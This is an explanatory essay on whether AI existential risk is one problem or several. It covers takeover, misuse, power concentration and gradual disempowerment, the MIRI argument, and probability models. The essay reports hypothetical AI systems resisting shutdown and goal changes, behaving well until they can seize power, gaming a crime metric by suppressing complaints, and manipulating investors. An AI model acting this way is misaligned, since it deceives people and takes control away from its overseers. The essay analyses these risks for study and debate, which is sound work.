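# Is AI risk one problem or several? Likelihood, self-correction, solvability and who benefits

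## What kinds of catastrophe could AI cause?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems, or people who use them, permanently ruin humanity's future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control. Many leading AI scientists signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The concern is mainly about systems more capable than today's. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

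Researchers fear several outcomes besides extinction. AI systems could take control and leave people alive. A dictator could use obedient AI to rule permanently. Humans could also keep control and avoid every disaster, yet still build a future far worse than it could have been.

Much of the technical work on these dangers concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Kasirzadeh describes two claims behind the fear that a misaligned system, which pursues something else, would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. In a thought experiment credited to the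 computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Humans need those resources too, so the system harms them without any malice. Philosophers dispute both theses. Alignment also doesn't determine whose intentions a system serves, so an aligned system controlled by a would-be dictator would help the dictator.

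### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, and often most, in deciding what to do now. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017. In *‘Longtermism’*, he distinguishes the view that improving the long-term future is one key moral priority of our time from strong longtermism, which holds that it is the key priority. He wanted a name that did not mention existential risk, because someone can care about one without the other. A person who expects a high chance of extinction this century has reason to prevent it for the sake of people alive now. Someone who cares about the far future may prefer to modestly improve its laws or values rather than prevent a catastrophe.

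Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Kasirzadeh's everyday example, a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice and a wrong answer costs $500,000 on average, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

The same arithmetic produces very large numbers when the outcomes include the whole future. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, or 10<sup>17</sup> lives, so a 0.1% chance gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup> (100 trillion) lives. This figure is no more reliable than the guessed probability used to calculate it. It also doesn't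 settle what anyone should do, because an action must foreseeably change those people's prospects.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the long-run future could have had, whether or not anyone dies. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 divided such catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly acquire. In human extinction, humanity dies out before that stage. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a form that is very bad and cannot be fixed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape but later permanently loses its prospects.

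In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) instead sorts catastrophes by what becomes permanent. His classes are extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a civilisation that continues in a terrible form, with little or no value). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a collapse after which people live as foragers forever because the catastrophe has ruined the environment they would need to rebuild. His example of dystopia was a totalitarian regime that gains global power and enslaves the population. Such a dystopia depends on lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for so long that later generations cannot change them.

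In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses the difficulties of defining existential catastrophe as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day lack usable energy, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also should not be limited to *Homo sapiens*, since our descendants might evolve into another species without any loss. She therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where sentient means able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Even this definition leaves out a permanent tyranny, which could be similarly bad.

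Greaves therefore considers defining the term by the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could tell at the time whether such an event had happened. A worldwide dictatorship might look permanent and fall after thirty years. Even a trivial act, such as helping a stranger across the road, might qualify, because it could change which people are later born, and one of them might become a worldwide dictator. She favours defining the term by the loss of expected value, which depends on what the evidence supports beforehand, though she calls her argument for this definition less than watertight.

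She also points out that how bad extinction would be depends on contested ethics. If what matters is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction prevents a vast amount of good. Other moral theories give much less weight to bringing new happy people into existence, or much more to preventing suffering, and under some of these extinction might not be bad on that scale. People who hold such views may still regard a lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe. People who agree on every probability can therefore rank the outcomes differently if they hold different moral theories.

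### Human extinction and total extinction

MacAskill distinguishes two meanings of "extinction." Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, including any descendant species and any human minds copied onto computers. Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Such systems might kill all humans and then run their own civilisation for billions of years, which would be human extinction but not total extinction. A pandemic that killed all humans might not be total extinction either, if another species later evolved high intelligence.

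Greaves argues that the replacement of humans by another kind of being, such as an AI civilisation, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient. Even AI systems without feelings might go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Ord's definitions allow for a similar view, since according to *Are existential risks just about humanity?* he wants the word "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Killing eight billion people would still be unacceptable, but these arguments mean that the loss to the present generation and the loss to the long-run future need to be assessed separately.

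Conversely, an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a misaligned AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

MacAskill observes that most alignment work does little to prevent total extinction, because a misaligned AI would itself be a surviving form of intelligent life. The work mainly improves futures in which intelligent life continues. He separates four aims that people often merge: making sure there is any future at all, making human control more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better.

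### Six outcomes

| Outcome | A concrete case | Who holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death through misuse of AI | A terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, releases it and kills most people on Earth. | Any human survivors |
| AI takeover with human extinction | Misaligned AI systems seize the world's armies and factories and kill every human. | AI systems |
| AI takeover with human survivors | Misaligned AI systems seize all power but keep a human population alive on a small part of the Earth. | AI systems |
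| Gradual disempowerment | Companies, voters and governments hand over one decision after another until human wishes no longer affect events. | AI systems, or institutions that AI runs |
| Power concentration | A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI and rules everyone else for good. | A small group of humans |
| Human-led future of low value | Humans stay in charge and settle other star systems, but spend nearly all their resources on endless temples to a favoured god. | Humans |

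One of these outcomes can lead to another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. In its story where nobody intends to kill, gradual disempowerment ends close to human extinction. Robots become the main producers and consumers, then a majority of voters. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, and most of the remaining humans starve.

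In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, two states program "red lines" into fleets of military drones. Each violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a further line, until the war kills almost everyone. The humans chose the policy but lost control of its consequences, so the case falls somewhere between misuse and an accident. Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. The stories show that a path is conceivable but include no estimate of how probable it is.

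Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out a slower, "accumulative" route, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and similar harms weaken institutions over years until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy and the state might keep running efficiently while humans lose their influence over both.

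Researchers also differ on what counts as an "existential catastrophe". In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses "Surviving" for avoiding a future of roughly zero value and "Flourishing" for the quality of the future if we do survive. A human-led future that achieved a tenth of its potential would count as survival in his terms. Yet an event that locked in such a future would destroy a large fraction of the possible value, which would make it an existential catastrophe under the broader definition that Greaves discusses. Power concentration is even harder to classify. Ord's category of dystopia includes a permanent totalitarian regime, whereas MacAskill lists reducing the human concentration of power among ways to improve Flourishing. Either classification can be right, because a future under one ruler could be anything from excellent to horrific, depending largely on what the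 ruler wants.

### Four questions behind one probability

Anyone deciding which of these outcomes to work on needs to know how likely each one is, and the evidence is mostly expert judgement. They also need to know whether the problem is self-correcting, meaning that its early harms lead people who can fix it to do so before the damage is permanent. Ord told Fitch that societies have learned well from trial and error but cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, because they would not get another chance. Smaller failures might still give people warning of some dangers but not others.

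MacAskill argues that most people, out of both self-interest and moral conviction, care far more about avoiding a near-term catastrophe than about how well the distant future goes. If so, the wider world will put more effort into preventing mass death than into improving a mediocre future. He thinks the strongest argument against his own case for working on Flourishing is that extra work might not solve the problem.

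Public debate often reduces all of this to "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings disaster. Axios collected estimates ranging from around 10% to 99.99%. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has given an estimate himself, as saying that anyone estimating such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. The writer Isaac King, cited in the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, notes that some people include dystopias and others only extinction, and that some count only disasters before a date such as 2040. Surveys can have the same ambiguity. A 2023 survey described in Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* asked AI researchers for the chance of human extinction or "similarly severe and permanent disempowerment", so one answer covers several rows of the table.

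Giving a probability makes optimism more precise, because a self-described optimist might mean a risk below 1% or a risk below 20%. But two people who both put the risk at 20% may have different catastrophes in mind. One might fear that misaligned AI will kill everyone, and the other might fear a dictator with perfectly obedient AI. Research that makes AI systems more obedient addresses the first danger but may increase the second, so the two people can disagree about what to do even though they give the same probability.

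A single probability would be enough if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless, because we could then only change the odds of getting one or the other. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful where futures vary continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi think futures do vary this way, and they illustrate the problem with ignoring this through a hypothetical choice. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would lock in authoritarian controls that make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future with neither the government nor extinction is worth 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has 0.95, but someone who looked only at the probability of catastrophe would accept it.

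## Do the dangers share one cause and one solution?

Some researchers think the differences among the six outcomes matter little, because the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would decide everything. ASI means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. They think an ASI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, while one with the right goals could deal with whatever problems remained. Other researchers think humanity could align every AI system it builds and still lose most of its future. Both sides rely on argument and analogy, since nobody has built an ASI.

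### The argument for a single problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for the single-problem view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, which their colleagues wrote separately and both men reviewed, sets out the reasoning in explicit steps.

The argument begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In about a year, AI systems for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, partly because computer hardware has advantages over the brain. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can also give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of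 the birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve.

MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently. Completing a long and difficult task requires changing plans as obstacles appear while still aiming for the same result, and MIRI regards this as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish has no human-like desires, but it keeps looking for a way to win no matter what its opponent plays. An AI system that was equally persistent in the real world would have reason to avoid being switched off, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and also to resist changes to its goal.

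The next step is that developers cannot choose the goal. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts a neural network until it behaves as they want, rather than writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans acquired desires that only roughly served that end, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food. This taste once led people to nutritious meals and now leads them to junk food. Testing might not reveal the problem in an AI, because a system that intended to seize power would behave well until it had a real opportunity.

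The last step of the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. It could use up the matter and energy that people need to live. It could kill humans to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or its factories could make the Earth too hot and polluted for life. MIRI's minimum estimate of its abilities is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal people, which gives each of them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that having to run experiments would slow them down, but still expects them to defeat humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat a medieval one.

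One objection relies on the economic law of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. An AI might therefore keep humans around to trade with. MIRI replies that this holds only while trading gains more than taking the partner's resources would. For example, after the car was invented, humans stopped trading with horses and turned many of them into glue.

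If every step of the argument is right, it doesn't matter whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a company builds the first superintelligence, because none of them would control it. Terrorists and dictators could not use it either. The argument therefore predicts an AI takeover and also rules out misuse and power concentration as dangers of superintelligence.

### The premise that matters most

The conclusion depends above all on the premise that nobody can choose a superintelligence's goals. If developers could choose them, the system might be just as capable and persistent, but there would again be several dangers instead of one, because what it did would depend on who gave the orders. A terrorist group could ask for a pathogen, and a president could ask for permanent rule.

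Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book, that "nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." They describe how xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. They agree that current systems seem helpful in typical cases, but point to a steady stream of failures like this one.

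These failures are good evidence that developers lack precise control, but weaker evidence for extinction, which requires more than imprecise goals. An AI that cared about people only slightly might take over and still leave them the Earth, since one planet would be a tiny share of the resources within its reach. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the further claim, made in *Resources for Chapter 5*, that AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

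The comparison with evolution only partly supports this stronger claim. Human desires drifted away from passing on genes, but not completely, since many people still want children and almost everyone still wants enough food to survive. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in its list of critiques of the book. The answer to Carlsmith's question determines whether imperfect alignment leads to extinction, a takeover with survivors, or neither.

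### Would aligned superintelligence solve the rest?

The single-problem view also depends on the claim that a superintelligence with good goals would address the other dangers. It could presumably design vaccines, detect dangerous AI systems built by others and help people settle their disputes. Some of Yudkowsky's early proposals described such an AI. In one, the AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with rules that removed some of the ways people can harm one another. In another, called coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

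An AI that did what humanity would want after ideal reflection would, almost by definition, prevent tyranny and avoid wasting the future. But alignment usually means only getting a system to serve its developers or users, whose intentions may be selfish or mistaken. Solving alignment in this sense would prevent an AI takeover but would not determine what people do with the AI. There is a separate dispute about whether people could safely ask it to fix the remaining problems.

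### The arguments for several problems

After a 2019 conference on beneficial AI, one researcher who had attended was struck by how different the participants' reasons for concern were, and separated them into six arguments:

- A superintelligence that maximised a simple goal would seize power and build a future with very little of what people value.
- Even if people knew exactly what goal to give an AI, they do not know how to build a system that pursues it.
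- AI systems that only match humans could come to dominate the economy, and competition would punish any company or country that slowed down to align them.
- No human, and no existing institution, would reliably keep good values through thousands of years of enormous power.
- People could use obedient AI to invent terrible weapons or run a police state that nobody could overthrow.
- AI will change the world so much that its direction is worth influencing. In a stronger version, humans would become the second most intelligent species and so lose control of their future.

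The researcher later came to see the arguments about maximisers, unintended goals, economic competition and a more intelligent species as parts of one "second species" argument, which is close to MIRI's, but kept misuse separate. They also stopped regarding the unreliability of human values as an AI safety problem, though it could still ruin the future however it is classified.

A growing number of arguments for the same conclusion can be a bad sign, because people who keep their conclusion while changing their reasons may be looking for excuses to believe it. The researcher who gave this warning also offered nuclear weapons as a reason not to take it too far. Before anyone had built one, a worried person could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, an unexpectedly large chain reaction, or political instability. All four fears had the same source, but proving that the chain reaction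 would stay small would not have helped prevent a deliberate attack.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the story about two fleets of military drones, argues that alignment is not enough for "AI existential safety" (preventing AI systems from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction). Alignment research usually considers one AI system and one person or institution, but the world will contain many of each. Even if every drone in the story followed its instructions perfectly, the war would still kill almost everyone.

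Critch also used his own judgement to score areas of research out of ten for how much they help existential safety. He gave 1 to teaching AI systems what people prefer, because companies already have strong reasons to do that. He gave 8 to both holding AI systems and companies accountable and interpretability, the study of how a system produces its outputs. An alignment researcher who reviewed the scores disagreed with the ranking and was much more optimistic than Critch that existing governance would cope.

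A more fundamental challenge to the single-problem view is that a catastrophe may not require superintelligence. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with her accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms reinforce one another until society collapses. None of these smaller harms requires a system that is smarter than humans or has its own goals.

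Kasirzadeh doesn't try to determine how much damage a society can absorb before collapse becomes irreversible. Her hypothesis therefore describes how collapse could happen without showing that it is underway. If she is right, solving alignment would leave much of the danger in place, because people can use AI systems that do exactly what they are told to spread disinformation and attack banks.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk since the field's early days, calls the risks "disjunctive", meaning any one of them is enough to cause failure. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists many of them. For instance, power might corrupt the people who control AI, or AI might manipulate human values without anyone intending it. He thinks a good outcome requires solving nearly all of these problems.

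A long list does not show that the problems are separate, though. Dai and Kokotajlo, in *The Main Sources of AI Risk*, acknowledge that some of their entries are causes or subcategories of others. A critic objected that Dai had explained few of his problems in enough detail to justify much confidence, and asked whether each would still look serious to someone who knew that the better-known arguments were false. Dai replied that he had written many of them with that situation in mind, where someone has already built an aligned AI.

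### Cause, remedy and loss

People who ask whether AI risk is one problem may be asking whether its possible outcomes share a cause, a remedy or a loss. Two outcomes share a remedy if the same work would prevent both, and a loss if both would destroy the same value. They can share any one of these without the others. The table compares the six outcomes on all three, taking the cause from the MIRI argument and using the narrower sense of alignment.

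| Outcome | Cause: must an AI have goals nobody chose? | Remedy: would alignment prevent it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death through misuse of AI | No, a person chooses the goal | Only if the system serves a developer who forbids such uses | Billions of lives, and the long-run future if the survivors never recover |
| AI takeover with human extinction | Yes | Yes, if every sufficiently powerful system is aligned | Everyone alive, and all future human lives |
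| AI takeover with human survivors | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Human control of the future |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, competition between obedient systems could be enough | Partly | Human influence, and possibly lives later |
| Power concentration | No | No, and it could make the ruler's task easier | Everyone else's freedom, and much of the future if the ruler's values are poor |
| Human-led future of low value | No | No | Most of what the future could have been worth |

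Only the two kinds of AI takeover clearly share a cause. A broader explanation could cover nearly all six dangers, such as "humanity builds very powerful technology before it is wise enough to use it." That may well be true, but it gives an engineer or a government much less guidance than "this system has the wrong goal."

Alignment also fails as a shared solution. MIRI's main proposal, a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until people know how to align it, would address more of the dangers. While the halt lasted, no terrorist or dictator could use a superintelligence, and no superintelligence could take over. But people could still misuse existing systems, and the halt would not improve the values of whoever was in charge.

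The halt could also create dangers. MIRI wants an "off switch" that would confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured locations. This would make the work easier to stop, but it could also give great power to the governments or companies that ran those locations. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says that measures against one bad scenario may amplify another, and identifies the tension between controlling AI and distributing it as an important case. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it also gives the technology to more people who might misuse it.

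The six outcomes are most alike in their effect on the long-run future, since any of them could destroy most of its value. Their effects on people alive today are very different. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that a rush to superintelligence would ruin hopes for a good future and also slaughter people who are alive now. A human-led future of low value might not harm anyone alive today and might even seem wonderful to them.

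When two dangers would destroy the same future, the value of preventing one depends on whether the other happens. If an AI takeover and a dictatorship are two such dangers, preventing the takeover saves that future only if nobody then establishes the dictatorship.

### When several problems must all be solved

Suppose that three problems are independent, that leaving any one unsolved would lose nearly all of the future's value, and that humanity has an 80% chance of solving each. The chance of solving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If researchers solve one of them, the chance rises only to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, because either of the other two could still cause that loss.

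More generally, the benefit of improving one problem's chance is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of solving all the others. This makes progress worth much less in a world that is failing elsewhere:

| Change in the chance of solving each problem | Overall chance before | Overall chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 5.6 points |
| From 60% to 80% | 21.6% | 51.2% | 29.6 points |

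Both changes would add 20 points if there were a single problem, but with three, the same improvement adds about five times as much in a world that starts at 60% as in one that starts at 20%.

Under the formula, an equal improvement also raises the overall chance most when it is made on the problem humanity is least likely to solve. If the chances of solving three problems are 90%, 90% and 30%, the overall chance is 24.3%. Raising the 30% to 40% adds 8.1 percentage points, whereas raising one of the others to 100% adds only 2.7. But an equal improvement may not be available, since a problem may have a low chance of being solved because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

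Dai uses this structure to argue that a long pause in AI development could be worth surprisingly more than a short one. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of length x is 1 − 1/2<sup>1 + x/10</sup>. If x is in years, that chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. The chance of solving all four such problems is 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai chose the curve for illustration, and people who agree that the chances multiply still disagree about how long a pause would be worthwhile.

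The number of problems matters less than how serious they are. Ten independent problems that each have a 1% chance of ruining the future still leave about a 90% chance of avoiding all ten. Dai's conclusion holds only if several of his problems are both serious and distinct, which his critic doubted.

The calculations so far also assume that the problems are independent, which they probably are not. A competent government might handle all of them well, and a reckless race between companies might make all of them worse. The next table keeps an 80% chance for each of the three problems and changes only how the failures are correlated.

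| How the failures go together | Chance of solving all three | Chance after fully solving one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| They depend partly on how competent the world is | 60.8% | 68% | 7.2 points |
| They are independent | 51.2% | 64% | 12.8 points |
| They never happen together | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

If the three failures always happen together, they can be treated as one problem in forecasts, even though they remain separate problems. Humanity either solves all three or none. Fixing only one would achieve nothing, because the other two would still go wrong in every case where the fix was needed.

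The row about competence assumes a 50% chance that the world is competent and solves everything. Otherwise, it has a 60% chance of solving each problem. Raising the chance of a competent world from 50% to 75% would increase the overall chance of solving every problem from 60.8% to 80.4%, a gain of 19.6 points, compared with 7.2 points from fully solving one problem. This could justify work on better institutions or on slowing the race, although the numbers don't show whether raising competence that much would be easier than solving one problem.

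The opposite pattern could arise if tight control of AI leads to tyranny and wide distribution leads to misuse. The world may then suffer one or the other but rarely both, and a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. Suppose a measure raises the chance of avoiding misuse from 80% to 90% but lowers the chance of avoiding tyranny from 80% to 70%. If the chance of avoiding a third danger stays at 80% and the dangers are otherwise independent, the chance of avoiding all three falls from 51.2% to 50.4%.

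No one has measured these correlations, and they may differ between pairs of outcomes. Not every part of AI risk requires several things to go right. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways for humanity to survive, any one of which is enough: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper compares the four to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice.

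Correlation has the opposite effect here, lowering humanity's chance of survival. If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of working and they are independent, that chance is about 94%. If they either all work or all fail, it is 50%. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by estimating each protection's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. That assumption can make a large difference. Researchers who cannot tell when an AI system is deceiving them, for example, may fail to align it and also fail to notice that they need to switch it off.

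## How could long-run value be lost without an AI takeover?

Even if one of those four protections works and no AI system ever seizes power, long-run value could still be lost in three ways. Institutions could start to ignore people they no longer need. A small group could use obedient AI to rule everyone else. A free and prosperous society could also make a moral mistake that wastes most of what it might have achieved. The case for each danger rests on historical comparisons, economic reasoning and simplified models, because no society has yet been able to manage without the work of most of its people.

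### Pursuing what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI catastrophe will probably develop slowly, rather than begin with a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He expects this slow failure because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count the votes and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't work this way, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it should improve our ability to reach easily measured goals much faster than our ability to reach hard-to-measure ones.

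Suppose a city gives an AI system the job of reducing crime and judges it by the number of reported crimes. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined such a system making the report form longer. Fewer people fill it in, the figures improve, and somebody soon spots the trick. The city might then add a survey of how safe residents feel. The system can now score well by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expects law enforcement to do this eventually. Each correction removes only the tricks that people can see. When the corrections become too complicated for people to design, the city has AI design them too, and judges the new system by another measurable target.

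Christiano expects the same pattern elsewhere. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors in these companies would try to use the proceeds to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. People really would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning about what future to build would gradually stop affecting what happened.

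Hobson himself found the policing example fairly reassuring, because a system that learns only by trial and error has to cause several public scandals before it finds a method nobody notices. He expected the result to be no worse than modern capitalism. But he assumed systems only a little better than those of 2019, and his argument requires people to notice the early failures and respond in time.

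The researcher Carl Shulman raised a more serious objection, that the slow failure would not stay slow. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, unless they have already lost the power to undo it, in which case AI systems will go on to take nearly complete control. Christiano largely agreed. He expected robots to take over soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, and accepted that his description was misleading in this respect. He had concentrated on the slow stage because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

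Christiano also presented the scenario as a result of failing to solve alignment, so it better describes how an AI takeover might begin than how long-run value could be lost without one. An explanation that doesn't involve a takeover has to show how people could lose control even though every AI system does what its user asks.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to provide that explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They add that these institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every known society.

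In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Most production is therefore by people and for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex jobs. AI might be able to do those jobs too. If so, a company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster competitors. People would also have less reason to spend years training for work they expected AI to take over, so employers would depend on AI even more.

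People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise early in the transition to full automation, then collapse before it is complete.

A society could become much richer while its people lose influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then raises production to 1,000 units. If the workers' share falls to 12%, they earn 120 units, twice as much as before, but direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 3%, workers earn 30 units, half of what they earned before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

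The first situation could also turn into the second. AI-run companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland and solar panels. If that tripled the price of what people need to live, an income of 120 would buy only what 40 used to buy.

Governments might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. "Rentier states", which live on oil or other resource revenues instead of taxing their citizens, can be less responsive to them and can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. The comparison supports the argument but doesn't prove it. Norway has large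 oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil.

Culture depends on people too, because ideas need human minds to survive. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how destructive it could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, the conversations entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, so the example mainly shows that AI systems can help keep a pattern of behaviour in circulation. It is much weaker evidence that such patterns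 could come to dominate human culture.

A whole country could go through the process as follows. Companies replace most of their staff with AI, and the government taxes the companies to pay every citizen an income. Citizens are richer than their parents and still vote. Laws become so complicated that ministers ask AI systems what to propose and how to write it. The companies then lobby for lower taxes and threaten to move abroad. The government can't function without the companies, whereas the unemployed can't strike. Citizens' payments shrink while land and energy become more expensive. Every AI system has done what its owner or user asked, and nobody has seized power.

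The citizens' income is the obvious safeguard in this story, and would probably be necessary in some form. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI use to people being unable to afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk has to be managed through how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that redistribution makes people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If that government stops serving its citizens, they lose their income as well as their political influence.

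They also doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both public attitudes and government policy. A company that gained from replacing workers could do the same.

### Would property and AI advisers keep people in control?

The strongest objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people would own the AI. They could also have loyal AI advisers that explained what the government was doing, warned them about manipulation and managed their investments. If alignment works well enough to provide such advisers, it's hard to see why people would hand over their power by mistake.

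This is a good answer to Christiano's story about deceived investors, because an aligned adviser wouldn't deceive its client. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that advocate for people as a possible remedy. But good advice doesn't remove competition. An adviser could truthfully tell a factory owner that keeping her human managers will bankrupt her. Each owner who replaces her managers makes it harder for the others to keep theirs, even if all of them would prefer that people kept their jobs.

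Advisers might help the owners negotiate a binding agreement, which would be much easier if one government could enforce it. An agreement between countries would be harder, because a country that gave up some of the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence could end up weaker than countries that didn't.

Property may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example doesn't show that well-invested owners would lose out, because a good adviser might have told the aristocrats to sell some land and buy factories. But owners also need police and courts to enforce their claims. A government that ran both with AI and no longer needed the owners' cooperation could take their property.

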